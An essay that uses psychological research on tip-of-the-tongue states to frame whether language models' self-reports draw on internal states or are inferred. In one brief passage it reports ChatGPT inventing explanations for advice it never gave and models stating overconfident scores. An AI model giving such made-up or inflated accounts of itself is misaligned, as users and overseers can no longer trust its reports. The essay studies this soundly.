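# Direct access or inference: tip-of-the-tongue states and language models' reports about their own reasoning

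## The tip-of-the-tongue state and a model's account of itself

A tip-of-the-tongue state (TOT) is a person's feeling that they know a word they cannot produce and are about to recall it. Psychologists have run experiments on TOTs since 1966 but still disagree about whether the feeling comes from the stored word itself or from a quick judgement based on other things the person can recall. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar problem because they produce statements about what they know and why they answered as they did. Such a statement might draw on what happened inside the model, or it might be a guess that any reader of the conversation could make.

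The psychologists Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, describe how one of them boarded a plane and found a famous actor sitting across the aisle. He could list films the man had appeared in, including *The Godfather* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*, and could even name a character from *Joe Kidd*, but he couldn't recall the actor's name. He was so sure he knew it that he caught himself staring before he finally remembered the name Duvall.

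*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment that tested models' reports about their own choices. Researchers gave two of OpenAI's 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, extra training in choosing between two options on behalf of 100 imaginary people. One person might be choosing a condo and another a refrigerator, with the options described by five numerical attributes. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights that actually drove the choices at 0.54 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The reports were therefore partly accurate, but the correlations don't show where the information in them came from.

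Sometimes the origin of a model's account is obvious. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a new conversation in which the user brought up advice ChatGPT had supposedly given a month earlier, to hire a giraffe as chief executive of a startup. ChatGPT had never given this advice, so anything it wrote about the recommendation could only be improvised from the user's message.

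### The feeling and the failure

People often fail to recall a word they know. In a small share of these cases, called tip-of-the-tongue states (TOTs), recall feels imminent. *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (Brown and McNeill, 1966), which reported the first experiment on TOTs, placed them within this larger class of recall failures. TOTs occur in every language that researchers have examined, most often for proper names, and people in their eighties have roughly four to five times as many per week as people in their twenties.

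Some researchers have used the term for the retrieval failure alone. Freedman and Landauer, also in 1966, inferred a TOT whenever a person failed to recall an answer and later recognised it, without asking what the person felt. Schwartz (2006), in *Tip-of-the-tongue states as metacognition*, argued that this misses the phenomenon, because a TOT is an experience about one's memory, whereas temporary inaccessibility is a condition of the memory itself. A TOT can be mistaken only if it is defined as an experience, since a person could then have one about a word they never learned. That definition also means that only the person can tell when a TOT occurs, so every measurement of it relies on self-report.

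The feeling of knowing, a close relative of the tip-of-the-tongue state, is a judgement that one would recognise an answer one cannot recall. Hart, who introduced the standard method in 1965, asked people a question, asked those who failed whether they would know the answer if they saw it, and then gave them a recognition test. Their judgements predicted the results fairly well. The judgement can also come before any search. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, compare this quick version to a *Jeopardy!* contestant signalling that they can answer. A feeling of knowing does not require the answer to feel close. Someone can calmly judge that they would pick the capital of Mongolia out of a list, without feeling that they are about to recall the name.

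Pournaghdali, Schwartz and Soto (2025), in *Tip-of-the-Tongue and Feeling-of-Knowing Experiences Enhance Metacognitive Sensitivity*, collected TOT and feeling-of-knowing judgements on the same failures. Participants saw photographs of 400 famous people and 200 unknown ones. When they couldn't recall a last name, they said whether they were having a TOT and rated their feeling of knowing as high or low. The earlier work that the paper reviews suggests that the two judgements share some mechanisms but not others. For instance, a load on working memory affects them differently, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

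The best-known description of a TOT long predates these experiments and does not use the term. In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James (1890) wrote that when we try to recall a forgotten name there is a gap in consciousness, "but no mere gap". He described the gap as active, pulling us in a direction and making us reject a wrong name at once because it does not fit. He added that the gap feels different for different names. For him, trying in vain to recall "Spalding" was nothing like trying in vain to recall "Bowles". He considered the objection that if neither name is in the mind, both states seem to contain only the same bare effort, with nothing to make them differ. He answered that we can describe the difference only by borrowing the missing names, but that a difference can exist without having a name of its own.

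James also believed that our sense of where a thought is heading comes from brain processes that are already growing in strength and will shortly produce the thought. This is close to what psychologists now call direct access. His description doesn't prove direct access, though. The man on the plane could have rejected "Robert De Niro" because he knew what De Niro looks like, without any access to the name "Duvall".

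### Two levels and two views

Nelson and Narens supplied the vocabulary that most of this research uses. They split mental work into an object level, which handles tasks such as learning and retrieving, and a meta level, which holds a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring carries information up from the object level to the meta level, and control carries it back down. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, gives the example of a student preparing for an exam. Reading the material, relating it to what the student remembers and trying to memorise it belong to the object level, while tracking how that work is going and adjusting it belong to the meta level. On the plane, the search for the actor's name was object-level work, the conviction that the name would come was monitoring, and the decision to keep searching was control.

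According to the direct-access view, the stored word itself causes the feeling. The search partly activates the word, enough for the person to sense it but not to say it. On this view, a TOT directly reflects what is in memory and comes from the same process that would have produced the word.

On the inferential view, the feeling is a judgement, usually unconscious, based on cues other than the missing word, such as a familiar face or the film titles that come to mind. The person does not sense the stored name directly, but in effect concludes from recalling this much that they probably know the name too.

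Brown and McNeill explained the tip-of-the-tongue state as direct access. Cleary and Schwartz describe the recent consensus as closer to inference, though they disclose that they work in that tradition themselves. In a companion article, *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, Schwartz and Cleary (2025) trace the dispute to the assumption, which the memory researcher Endel Tulving had criticised, that mental processing, behaviour and experience all go together. They think one process can make recall fail while another produces the feeling. For example, a person might be unable to retrieve the sound of a name while the familiarity of the face makes them feel sure they know it.

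### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each input token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vectors, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass. The numbers the model computes during a forward pass are its activations, and "internal states" here refers to these activations.

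At the end of the pass the model assigns a score z to every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T, the "temperature", sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. A program then samples one token, which means it draws the token at random according to these probabilities. The program appends the token to the text and the process starts again, so a long answer takes hundreds or thousands of forward passes. Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers even when nothing in the model has changed.

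Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. The model produces this reasoning token by token, like any other text, and takes it in as input on later passes, so the reasoning can change the answer. This influence does not guarantee that the reasoning correctly describes the computation behind the answer.

The LessWrong post *AI chatbots don't know why they did it* argues that a chatbot immediately forgets its thought process and, when asked for an explanation, makes up a plausible one because it has learned from human writing what justifications sound like. The claim about forgetting is too strong. When a model writes an explanation after its answer, it can still draw on its internal states for the earlier tokens, which the system either keeps or recomputes from the same text. Those states may well contain the information needed for a true report. The post's doubt that ordinary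 training teaches a model to use that information is better founded.

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, they use chosen examples and feedback to turn it into an assistant with a particular manner, including how it talks about itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture. Post-training alone could also explain why chatbots answer differently when asked whether they are conscious. According to Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?*, most chatbots will probably deny it, while Anthropic's Claude 4 answered that it was uncertain.

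Post-training can also weaken the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note that post-training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because such training tends to reward answers that sound sure. They add that the confidence score a model writes out doesn't measure the same thing as the confidence researchers compute from its token probabilities, and the written scores are mostly too high.

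Researchers can also examine the model's internal states directly instead of relying on its words. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect some property from those states, such as whether a statement in the input is true. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. If the probe does well, the activations contain the information, but the model's self-reports may not use it.

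### The same question about people and models

The two levels carry over to models fairly easily. Producing an answer is object-level work, and a statement about that answer, such as how sure the model is or what decided it, is a meta-level report. In a model, direct access would mean that a self-report depends on the internal states it describes. Inference would mean that the model reconstructs its report from the visible prompt and output, as an outside reader could. Van Duijn and colleagues ask whether a model has privileged access, meaning access to its own states that an observer with the same behavioural data lacks.

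In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues (2026) liken facts that a model has stored but fails to recall to words on the tip of the tongue, though they don't claim that models have human-like cognitive processes. Their comparison concerns the object level, meaning the stored fact and the failure to recall it. A full TOT also includes the conviction that one knows the word, and studying that in models requires looking at what they report about themselves.

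Nelson and Narens treat introspection as behaviour that needs explaining. They compare this to the way a specialist in optics studies a telescope to find out what it shows correctly and what it distorts, whereas early astronomers took what they saw through it as the truth about the sky. Models' self-reports should also be treated as behaviour that needs explaining.

Checking whether the feeling or the self-report is true is part of that work, but we also have to establish whether it depends on the internal state it is about or only on cues that would have led an outsider to the same conclusion. The man on the plane was right that he knew the actor's name. He would have been right whether the stored name caused his feeling or he unconsciously inferred from the films and the face that he knew it, because people who know that much about an actor usually know the name. Similarly, in the tests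 that *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports, a simple probe given only the vectors of the input tokens matched the model's own performance, so even a good score there need not involve introspection.

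## Why a known word fails to come: blocking and incomplete activation

The man on the plane could list the actor's films, so he had identified the right person and was missing only the name. Psychologists explain this with a model in which a speaker finds a word in two stages, and they have two main hypotheses about what goes wrong in the second. The blocking hypothesis is that a related but wrong word interferes with retrieval, while the incomplete-activation hypothesis is that too little activation reaches the word's sound form.

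### From meaning to sound

Suppose someone hears the definition "an instrument that sailors use to measure the height of the sun or a star above the horizon" and tries to think of the word "sextant". The definition brings the idea of the instrument to mind, and the idea activates an entry for the word, which linguists call a lemma. The lemma holds the word's grammar, such as the fact that it is a noun with an ordinary plural, but not its sound. The person can't say the word until the second stage, when the lemma activates its sound form, which begins with an "s" and has two syllables, with the stress on the first.

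In these models, activation spreads along connections from one stored item to others, and a person can use an item only once its activation passes a threshold. In a TOT, the lemma passes the threshold but the full sound form does not. Oliver and Humphreys (2019), in *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat*, describe this two-stage model as the most widely accepted. Some of the evidence for it comes from languages with grammatical gender. Koriat and Nussinson, in *What Do We Know When We Forget?*, cite a 1997 study in which Italian speakers in a TOT correctly guessed the gender of the missing word. Gender is part of a word's grammar, so the speakers seem to have completed the first stage.

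### The blocking hypothesis

The American psychologist Robert Woodworth proposed the blocking hypothesis in textbooks from 1929 onwards. He wrote that a person struggling to recall a word "seems to start towards the goal but to stray into a blind alley". Someone looking for "sextant" might think of "secant", reject it, and find that it keeps coming back. Woodworth thought that the wrong word gains strength from having just come to mind, and that this strength would fade after a rest.

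Diaries of everyday TOTs are consistent with blocking. Alan Brown's *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (1991) describes a 1984 study by Reason and Lucas in which participants wrote down the wrong words that came to mind. The participants rated more than three quarters of these words as ones they had used more often or more recently than the target. But a diary can't show that the wrong word caused the failure, because the wrong word might come to mind only after retrieval of the right one has failed.

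Jones (1989), in *Back to Woodworth*, therefore supplied the wrong words himself and called them interlopers. He gave people definitions of rare words and presented one interloper just before or just after each definition. For "medieval forerunner of chemistry", where the target is "alchemy", the interloper was "axial", which has the same first letter and number of syllables. Other interlopers were related to the target in meaning, in both sound and meaning, or in neither. People reported more TOTs when the interloper sounded like the target, especially when it came after the definition, as the search was starting. Whether the interloper was related in meaning made no difference. Maylor (1990), in *Age, blocking and the tip of the tongue state*, found the same effect of sound in people aged 52 to 78, although it was smaller in the older ones.

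These results support blocking less strongly than they seem to, because Jones counted only TOTs and did not report how often people recalled the target. Suppose that "axial" raises the number of TOTs from 10 to 15 in every 100 attempts. Without the interloper, people might have recalled "alchemy" in those five extra attempts, which would mean it hurt recall, or they might have drawn a complete blank, which would mean it brought them closer to the word. Each definition also always came with the same type of interloper, so the definitions paired with similar-sounding words could have produced more TOTs because they happened to be harder.

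Meyer and Bock (1992), in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon: Blocking or partial activation?*, fixed both problems. They counted correct answers as well as TOTs, and rotated the extra words so that every definition appeared with every type of extra word. In their first experiment, 411 students worked through 36 of Jones's definitions. The students recalled the target 1,013 times after a similar-sounding word, 951 after one related in meaning and 917 after an unrelated one. The students had slightly fewer TOTs after similar-sounding words (628) than after unrelated ones (658), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

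In a second experiment, 348 students tried to name the word for each definition without help and saw an extra word only if they failed. They then gave 108 correct answers after similar-sounding words, 49 after words related in meaning, and 28 after unrelated words. If similar-sounding words blocked the target, they should have led to the fewest correct answers.

Meyer and Bock also found that Jones had seen the opposite because his similar-sounding words had been paired with unusually hard targets. When they put the definitions back into his original groups, the similar-sounding words again went with the fewest correct answers (375, against 577 for unrelated words), even though most of these extra words were new. In the second experiment, before any extra word appeared, students recalled the targets from Jones's similar-sounding group only about three-fifths as often as those from his unrelated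 group. Perfect and Hanley, in separate experiments published the same year, also traced Jones's effect to the choice of words.

Maylor had checked for this problem by giving seven people the definitions without interlopers, and had found no clear difference between the groups. But seven people is a small sample, and Meyer and Bock's data from 348 students are better evidence, at least about American students. Meyer and Bock are also cautious about their own method, because a word presented after the definition may come too late to affect ordinary word-finding and may only help or hinder the deliberate search that follows.

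### The incomplete-activation hypothesis

Brown and McNeill, who ran the 1966 experiment, explained the failure by comparing memory to a set of computer punch cards. The definition of "sextant" leads the person to the card where the word should be, but only a few of its letters are legible, perhaps "se" at the start and "t" at the end. Guided by these letters, the person finds "secant" and "sextet". On this account, the wrong words are by-products of the failure and come to mind because they share the sounds the person did retrieve. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon*, such a word, being more accessible, can at first seem to block the target even though the real problem is weak activation of the target.

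Deborah Burke and colleagues gave the most detailed version of this idea in 1991, which they called the transmission-deficit account. They proposed that the fault lies in the connections that carry activation from a word's meaning to its sounds. Using a word strengthens these connections, while disuse and ageing weaken them. When they are too weak, the sounds receive some activation but not enough for the person to say the word. The account predicts more TOTs for rare words, for words a person has not used lately, and in older people. It also predicts fewer TOTs when a person has just heard or said similar sounds. Someone who has just said "pit", for example, should find it easier to name Brad Pitt.

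The predictions about rare and neglected words have held up fairly well. In the diaries that Burke and colleagues collected, most TOTs involved words the person had not used often or recently. In *Mnemonic factors associated with the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, Barry, Ferrer and colleagues (2025) showed 80 adults aged 18 to 35 pictures of famous people and places, then asked when they had learned each name, how often they had retrieved it and when they had last done so. Each step back on a five-point recency scale multiplied the odds of a TOT, as opposed to successful recall, by about 1.5. Each step up on the frequency scale cut the odds by about a third. Names learned later in life also produced more TOTs. But all three measures were the participants' own estimates, and someone who has just failed to recall a name may well conclude that they haven't used it for a long time.

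In diaries, people also often report TOTs for the names of close friends and relatives, which seems to contradict the account. Barry and colleagues suggest that people try to retrieve these names more often, which gives them more chances to fail. A diary records failures but not all the successful attempts, so it can't show how likely any single attempt is to fail.

Both hypotheses can explain why TOTs increase with age. Over four weeks, the younger adults in Burke's diary study recorded an average of 3.9 TOTs, the middle-aged adults 5.4 and the older adults 6.6. Supporters of blocking say that older people are worse at suppressing wrong words, or that they know more words that can interfere. Either way, wrong words should come to mind more often in older people's TOTs, but Alan Brown's review reports that they come to mind less often. Older people can also say less about the missing word,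 such as its first letter or number of syllables. The transmission-deficit account explains both findings, because less activation reaching the sounds would bring up fewer fragments of the target and fewer words that share those fragments.

Experiments with similar sounds test the account more directly. A 2000 study by James and Burke, reported in Scientific American's *Explaining Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences*, attributed TOTs to weak connections among the sounds that make up a word. *The Relationship Between the Phonological Processing Network and the Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that in this type of experiment, people process similar-sounding words before the definition appears, so that they are less likely to use those words as deliberate hints. Processing these words first reduced TOTs. In other studies the paper reviews, saying a homophone beforehand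 reduced TOTs in older adults, and younger adults had fewer TOTs for words that sound like many other words. The last result is a problem for the blocking hypothesis, because each similar-sounding word is a potential blocker.

Encountering the target word itself beforehand has had mixed effects on TOTs. Barry and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastle and Burke in which people had fewer TOTs for common nouns that they had met in an earlier, unrelated task. Cleary and colleagues later had people study half the names just before the test, and this reduced TOTs for famous places but not for famous faces. If recent use strengthens the connections to a word's sounds, studying the names should have reduced TOTs for both.

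Kohn and colleagues raised a different objection in 1987. They reasoned that if a TOT is a slowed-down search, the fragments that come to mind should get steadily closer to the target, as in "n", then "neo", then "nepotism". They asked people to say whatever occurred to them during a TOT, and fewer than 1% of the TOTs with several reported fragments showed such a sequence. Alan Brown replies that this counts against incomplete activation only if people report every fragment, and in the order they occur. The transmission-deficit account also doesn't require fragments to get steadily closer to the target, because a weak connection can leave a person stuck with the same fragment.

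### Can a wrong word keep the right one away?

A wrong word might prolong a TOT that it did not cause. Burke and colleagues argued against blocking, yet in their diary study people took about three times as long to find the target when a related word had come to mind. Alan Brown counts this as evidence for blocking. But when a target is hard to find, the longer search may also give wrong words more time to come to mind, in which case the difficulty explains both the wrong word and the delay.

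If Woodworth was right that a rest lets a wrong word fade, a break should help people most when they have a wrong word in mind. Kornell and Metcalfe (2006) tested this in *Blockers Do Not Block Recall During Tip-of-the-Tongue States* and found that a break helped about equally in TOTs with and without such a word. Many TOTs also involve no wrong word that the person is aware of. A defender of blocking can suppose that an unconscious word is blocking recall, but this makes the hypothesis much harder to test.

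Oliver and Humphreys studied the words and fragments that come to mind when someone has a TOT for the same word twice. They gave 40 students the same 70 definitions of rare words in two sessions a week apart and asked them to think aloud for 15 seconds whenever they failed to find the word. After each attempt, the students saw the answer and said whether it was the word they had been looking for. The researchers excluded nearly half of the TOTs from the first session because they were for some other word. A week later, 84 of the remaining 312 (27%) recurred, even though the students had seen the answers. TOTs recurred more often when the student had not resolved them alone (41%) than when the student had (15%).

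Students came up with the same piece of information both times in 22 of the 84 repeated TOTs (26%) and in 57 of the 423 repeated "don't know" answers (13%). That recurring information concerned the word's sound or spelling in 13 of the 22 TOTs (59%) but in only 7 of the 57 "don't know" answers (12%). Those 13 cases are about 15% of all 84 repeated TOTs.

Oliver and Humphreys suggest that the search settles into a particular wrong pattern and that each failed attempt strengthens it. This partly resembles blocking, but in ten of the 13 cases where students repeated sound information, they repeated a letter, usually the correct first letter, such as "v" for "vineyard". The correct letters fit better with partial activation of the target. The clearest interloper was "speedometer", which one student produced twice when looking for "odometer". Oliver and Humphreys acknowledge that the students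 may simply have remembered what they had said the week before.

Gong and colleagues set the two hypotheses against each other using brain scans of 576 people aged 18 to 87, who had also tried to name 50 famous faces. For each person they divided the number of TOTs by the number of TOTs and correct names together. They then used diffusion imaging, which tracks how water moves along nerve fibres, to estimate the connections among eight brain regions involved in the sounds of words. One of their measures was global efficiency, which is higher when the paths between regions are short:

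E = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ 1/d(i, j)

Here n is the number of regions, d(i, j) is the length of the shortest path between regions i and j, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different regions. The researchers assumed that a better-connected network goes with a richer store of word sounds. A richer store should produce more TOTs under the blocking hypothesis, because it contains more competitors, but fewer under the transmission-deficit account, because it gives the target more support.

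People with higher global efficiency had more TOTs, which Gong and colleagues take as support for blocking. But the effect was small. A one-standard-deviation difference in efficiency went with a difference of 0.09 standard deviations in the TOT rate, compared with 0.34 for age. When the researchers split the sample into three age groups, the effect appeared only in people over 65. In some individual regions, better connections went with fewer TOTs, which Gong and colleagues attribute to those regions' role in resolving competition or detecting errors. They also concede that their main result could fit the transmission-deficit account if similar-sounding words suppress the target, leaving it with too little activation.

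Other imaging work points in the opposite direction. Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon: Cognitive, Neural, and Neurochemical Perspectives*, review studies that link frequent TOTs to poorer condition of the fibres connecting language regions and to lower network efficiency. These scans measure connections between brain regions, so they are only weak evidence about connections between words. The experiments that change what people hear or say just before they search for a word are better evidence, and they mostly favour incomplete activation. Wrong words may still make some TOTs worse, and Xie and Wang describe recent hybrid models that combine weak connections with poor suppression of competing words.

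### The missing word and the feeling of knowing it

Both hypotheses explain why someone can't say "sextant". Neither explains by itself why the person feels sure of knowing the word.

Incomplete activation does not imply direct access. The sounds of "sextant" could be partly active without the person sensing it, and the tip-of-the-tongue feeling could come from recognising the definition or recalling a picture of the instrument. Burke and colleagues did attribute the feeling to partial activation, and Koriat (1995) notes that many discussions of TOTs implicitly adopt the direct-access view, which Hart had put forward for the feeling of knowing.

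Blocking does not settle the matter either. A wrong word could shut out a target that is active enough for the person to sense. It could also produce the feeling itself. Koriat and Nussinson describe a proposal of this second kind, in which a definition brings up many candidates that fit it only roughly. The candidates interfere with finding the right word, and at the same time they strengthen the impression that it is about to come. Either explanation of the failure can therefore go with either explanation of the feeling:

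| Why the word fails to come | Direct access: the feeling comes from the target | Inference: the feeling comes from other cues |
|---|---|---|
| **Incomplete activation** | "Sextant" is too weakly active to say but active enough to sense. | The connection to the sounds of "sextant" is too weak, and the person feels sure because the definition is familiar or details of the instrument come to mind. |
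| **Blocking** | "Secant" shuts out "sextant", but the person still senses that "sextant" is active. | "Secant" shuts out "sextant", and the person feels close because "secant" and other candidates come to mind so readily. |

The distinction also affects how we should read Jones's experiment. Alan Brown reports an objection from Burke and colleagues, separate from the problem of the hard definitions. After a few TOTs, participants may notice that they often know something about how the missing word sounds. When they see "axial" next to the definition of "alchemy", they may treat it as partial knowledge of the target and report a TOT. The interloper would then have increased reports of the feeling without making anyone less able to recall the word.

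Evidence for incomplete activation has the same limit. If saying "pit" helps people name Brad Pitt, that supports the idea that a weak connection had kept them from recalling his name, but it doesn't show why they felt they knew it. To find that out, researchers have to change the feeling and the chance of recall separately, for instance by making a question more familiar without making its answer easier to retrieve.

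## Direct access: the feeling as a reading of the stored word

Someone in a TOT for "sextant" often knows something about the word, such as that it begins with "s", and may recognize it at once on hearing it. Supporters of the direct-access view argue that the best explanation for all of this, including the feeling itself, is that the stored word is partly active.

The direct-access view also offers a simple answer to an old puzzle. As Koriat (1993) points out, a person in a TOT is convinced they know a word they can't produce, so how do they know that they know it? On this view, they know because the word is in memory and they can detect it there.

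### Hart's memory monitor

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, reported two experiments on the feeling of knowing, with 22 and 16 people. When people failed to recall an answer, he asked them to predict whether they would recognise it, then gave them a recognition test. This method is now called recall-judgement-recognition. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, illustrate the recognition test with the question "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" and the choices Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Unlike a recall test, which treats all failures alike, a recognition test can pick out answers that are stored in memory ("available") but can't be retrieved with the cues at hand (not "accessible").

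Hart proposed that people have a process that monitors memory. As Koriat describes it, when a question arrives, the monitor would check whether the answer is in memory. If it is, the person searches for it, and if it isn't, they say "don't know" and save themselves the effort.

Hart later described this in terms of the strength of the link between a question and its answer, with one threshold for recall (R) and a lower one for the feeling of knowing (F). If s is the strength of the link, there are three possible outcomes:

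- s above R: the person recalls the answer.
- s between F and R: the person can't recall the answer but feels that they know it.
- s below F: the person can't recall the answer and feels that they don't know it.

The direct-access proposal explains why the feeling is usually right, because the strength of the stored word, s, determines both the feeling and the chance of recall. But nobody can measure s directly, which makes the proposal hard to test.

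Nelson and colleagues found a sign that the feeling guides people's searches, as a monitor should. When students gave no answer, they had searched longer if they later felt they knew it. But across all the questions they missed, search time did not reliably predict whether they would recognise the answer. The students rated their feelings after the search, so a long search may also have strengthened the feeling.

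### Brown and McNeill's experiment

Brown and McNeill looked for signs of the missing word in what people could say about it. In *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon*, they describe how one of them thought of Congress, Corinth and Concord while trying to recall Cornish, the street where a relative lived.

In their main experiment, they read 56 Harvard and Radcliffe students the definitions of 49 rare words, such as "apse", "nepotism" and "sampan". Students in a TOT raised their hands, guessed the word's first letter and number of syllables, and listed any words that came to mind, separating those that sounded like the target from those with a similar meaning. The experimenter then read out the target, and the students marked whether it was the word they had been looking for.

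The students reported 360 TOTs, in about 13% of all attempts. Brown and McNeill classed 233 as positive, because the student either accepted the target or had recalled the word they wanted, even if it was not the target. The other 127 were negative, because the student rejected the target and never came up with another word.

In the positive TOTs, students guessed the first letter correctly 57% of the time. They also listed 224 similar-sounding words and 95 with similar meanings. For "sampan", a flat-bottomed boat, the similar-sounding words included "Saipan", "sarong" and the invented "sympoon", while the words with similar meanings included "barge" and "junk". Of the similar-sounding words, 49% began with the target's first letter, compared with 8% of those with similar meanings.

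Brown and McNeill called this generic recall, because what the student recalls fits a class of words. The student may recall part of the word, such as its first letter or a suffix, or its abstract form, such as two syllables with the stress on the first.

Generic recall was more accurate when students were closer to finding the word. They guessed the first letter correctly in 42% of the 138 TOTs in which they only recognised the target when they heard it. This rose to 56% of the 36 in which they recalled the target unaided, and 66% of the 59 in which they recalled some other word that they had been looking for. (Together these come to 117 correct guesses out of 233, or 50%, which does not match the paper's overall figure of 57%.)

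Direct access predicts this pattern, since people should be able to report more letters of a more active word and recall it more easily. In Brown and McNeill's punch-card model, finding the right card with an incomplete word on it also produces the feeling. They suspected that the missing letters were faint rather than absent, because students sometimes later recalled the whole word without help.

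### What people can guess about a word they don't know

Brown and McNeill collected guesses only from students in a TOT, not from those who didn't know the word. Their experiment therefore can't show that people know more about a word in a TOT than after any other failure to recall it. Koriat and Lieblich (1974) illustrate the problem by asking whether the first name of the assistant who ran their experiment has two syllables or ten. Most readers will guess correctly, though they have never learned the name.

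Koriat and Lieblich repeated the experiment at the Hebrew University with 56 native English speakers and 62 rare words. This time, students who answered "don't know" had to guess too. The students reported 772 TOTs. The table gives the share of guesses that were right about the experimenters' target:

| Student's state | First letter | Last letter | Number of syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOT, recalled the target unaided | 79% | 53% | 92% |
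| TOT, accepted the target on hearing it | 35% | 47% | 65% |
| TOT, rejected the target and named no other word | 11% | 20% | 37% |
| "Don't know" | 10% | 17% | 38% |

Students who accepted the target on hearing it had guessed its first letter 35% of the time, compared with 10% for "don't know" responses. This advantage is less impressive than Brown and McNeill's 57% suggests. Only 66 of the positive TOTs (17%) were of this kind.

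In 72% of the positive TOTs, the student came up with a word other than the target, and Koriat and Lieblich scored the guesses against that word. This may have inflated the results, because a student who has already guessed "two syllables, starting with s" may settle on a word that fits. Some of the words that students supplied after rejecting the target were not English, and the first-letter guesses matched these 90% of the time. But the guesses also matched 77% of the time when the word roughly fitted the definition, as "junk" does for "sampan", so Koriat and Lieblich doubted that students choosing words to fit their guesses fully explained the matches.

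They also worked out how often students would be right by chance. With 26 letters, the obvious answer is about 4%. But some first letters are more common than others, and people know roughly which ones. The better estimate is

C = Σ g(l) × a(l)

where g(l) is the share of guesses that name the letter l, a(l) is the share of targets that begin with it, and the sum runs over the alphabet. For positive TOTs this came to 15%. Koriat and Lieblich use "class detection" for success that comes from knowing what such words are generally like, and "differential detection" for success that depends on the particular target.

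They found differential detection in positive TOTs but also, to their surprise, in "don't know" answers. They tentatively suggested that a word's meaning gives clues to its form. Medical terms tend to be longer than first names, for example, and someone who knows only that a word names a boat in Southeast Asia can guess its form better than someone who knows nothing about it.

Partial information therefore doesn't prove that the word is in memory. Still, people in a TOT seemed to know more than this kind of guessing would give them. Their guesses at the number of syllables correlated with the true number at 0.65 when they later accepted the target, but at only 0.19 when they had answered "don't know". Huebert and colleagues (2023) dispute that partial recall is any more accurate in a TOT.

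### Feeling sure about the wrong word

Negative TOTs are a bigger problem for the direct-access view. They made up about half of the TOTs in Koriat and Lieblich's experiment. In these TOTs, the students felt sure they knew the word, but their guesses about the target were hardly better than after a "don't know".

A supporter of direct access can reply that these people were looking for a different word, and that word caused the feeling. Nelson and colleagues include such cases among the possible forms of direct access. Their example is the question of which Union general won the Battle of Gettysburg. People who miss it tend to feel strongly that they know the answer, but they think of Grant or Sherman instead of Meade. The feeling could still come from a stored name, though not the one that answers the question.

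In 163 of the TOTs Koriat and Lieblich recorded, students did reject the target and then name the word they had been looking for. But when a student never names another word, there is no independent evidence that one was active. If supporters attribute every correct guess to the target and every wrong one to some unknown word, nothing in this experiment could count against their view.

Negative TOTs also make the 35% figure harder to interpret. The students decided whether to accept the target after making their guesses. Someone who had guessed "s" may have been more willing to accept "sampan" than someone who had guessed "m", which would raise the score for accepted targets and lower it for rejected ones. Pooling the 66 accepted targets with the 382 negative TOTs gives about 15% correct first letters, compared with 10% for "don't know". The pooled figure is probably too low, though, because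 some students who rejected the target may have correctly described another word.

### Whether the missing word stays active

Yaniv and Meyer (1987), in *Activation and Metacognition of Inaccessible Stored Information*, tested for partial activation without relying on guesses. Participants tried to recall rare words from definitions and rated their feeling of knowing for each word they missed. They then did a lexical-decision task, deciding as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a word. They responded faster to the words they had missed than to control words, especially when they had reported a strong feeling of knowing. Yaniv and Meyer concluded that the failed search had left the missed words partly active.

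This is better evidence for partial activation than the guesses are, because reaction times don't depend on which word a person is willing to accept. It is less clear that the activation causes the feeling. People recognise familiar words faster, and they probably also have stronger feelings of knowing for those words. A student who sails might respond quickly to "sextant" and feel sure of knowing it even if the definition had left no activation behind.

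Nelson and colleagues ran a similar test with the same weakness. They flashed each missed answer on a screen for about 27 milliseconds, then about 4 milliseconds longer each time until the student could read it. Students needed slightly fewer flashes for answers they had felt more sure of knowing (a correlation of −0.16).

### Recognition after a TOT

In their recognition test, Brown and McNeill told students the answer and asked whether it was the word they had wanted, so students could have said yes too readily. Brown and McNeill thought this unlikely, because most students claimed fewer than five positive TOTs in two hours. They also pointed to the 36 cases in which students had recalled the target before hearing it.

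Most researchers now ask people to pick the answer from a list that includes wrong answers, so that saying yes too readily doesn't help. Cleary and Schwartz report that TOTs strongly predict success on this kind of test. They also cite a 1973 study by Gardiner and colleagues, in which people were more likely to later recall a missed word if they had had a TOT for it. Together, these findings are much stronger evidence that TOTs are informative than Brown and McNeill's experiment alone.

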